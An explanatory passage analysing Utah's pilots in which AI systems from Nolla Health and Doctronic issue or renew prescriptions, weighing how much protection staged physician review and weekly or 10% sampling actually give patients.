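Utah is testing what happens when a state lets the professional step back gradually. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI can issue a first prescription for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, meaning ones that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives the price as $4.99 a month and up, and describes three stages of review:

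| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Checks a weekly sample |

In the first stage, a physician can stop a wrong prescription. In the second, a physician still reviews every case, but the patient may already be using the treatment. In the third, the system is checked instead of each case, and most patients receive a prescription that no physician has seen.

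The first stage alone is weak evidence for loosening the review. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 contained no errors. After 500, that chance falls below 1%, so the second stage is much more informative, provided the physicians catch the errors in the prescriptions they review. By then, 400 patients have taken part without a prior check. The trial in Pakistan gives some reason to doubt that physicians will catch every error when they can already see the AI's decision.

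Sampling has a similar weakness. It can reveal that a system has become unreliable, but it protects few individual patients. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions were wrong, a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

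On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This is a good answer about the patients treated up to then, but the plan was always to end that review. Three days before the board's letter, Bressman (2026) had called the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*.

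Nolla's pilot is more cautious about what the AI can prescribe, but the decision is harder because a first prescription, unlike a renewal, doesn't start from a doctor's earlier diagnosis. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla runs for twelve months and states that it is not an endorsement. Patients who are physically harmed can still seek remedies under any law the agreement doesn't waive. Federal law also applies, and the FDA holds that software that makes recommendations to patients rather than professionals meets the definition of a device, even if the agency doesn't always enforce the requirements.

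The short list limits the harm a wrong prescription can do, but it can't confirm that the patient has acne. If the software mistook another skin condition for acne in the third stage, a physician would discover the mistake only if the case was in the weekly sample or the patient saw a doctor anyway.
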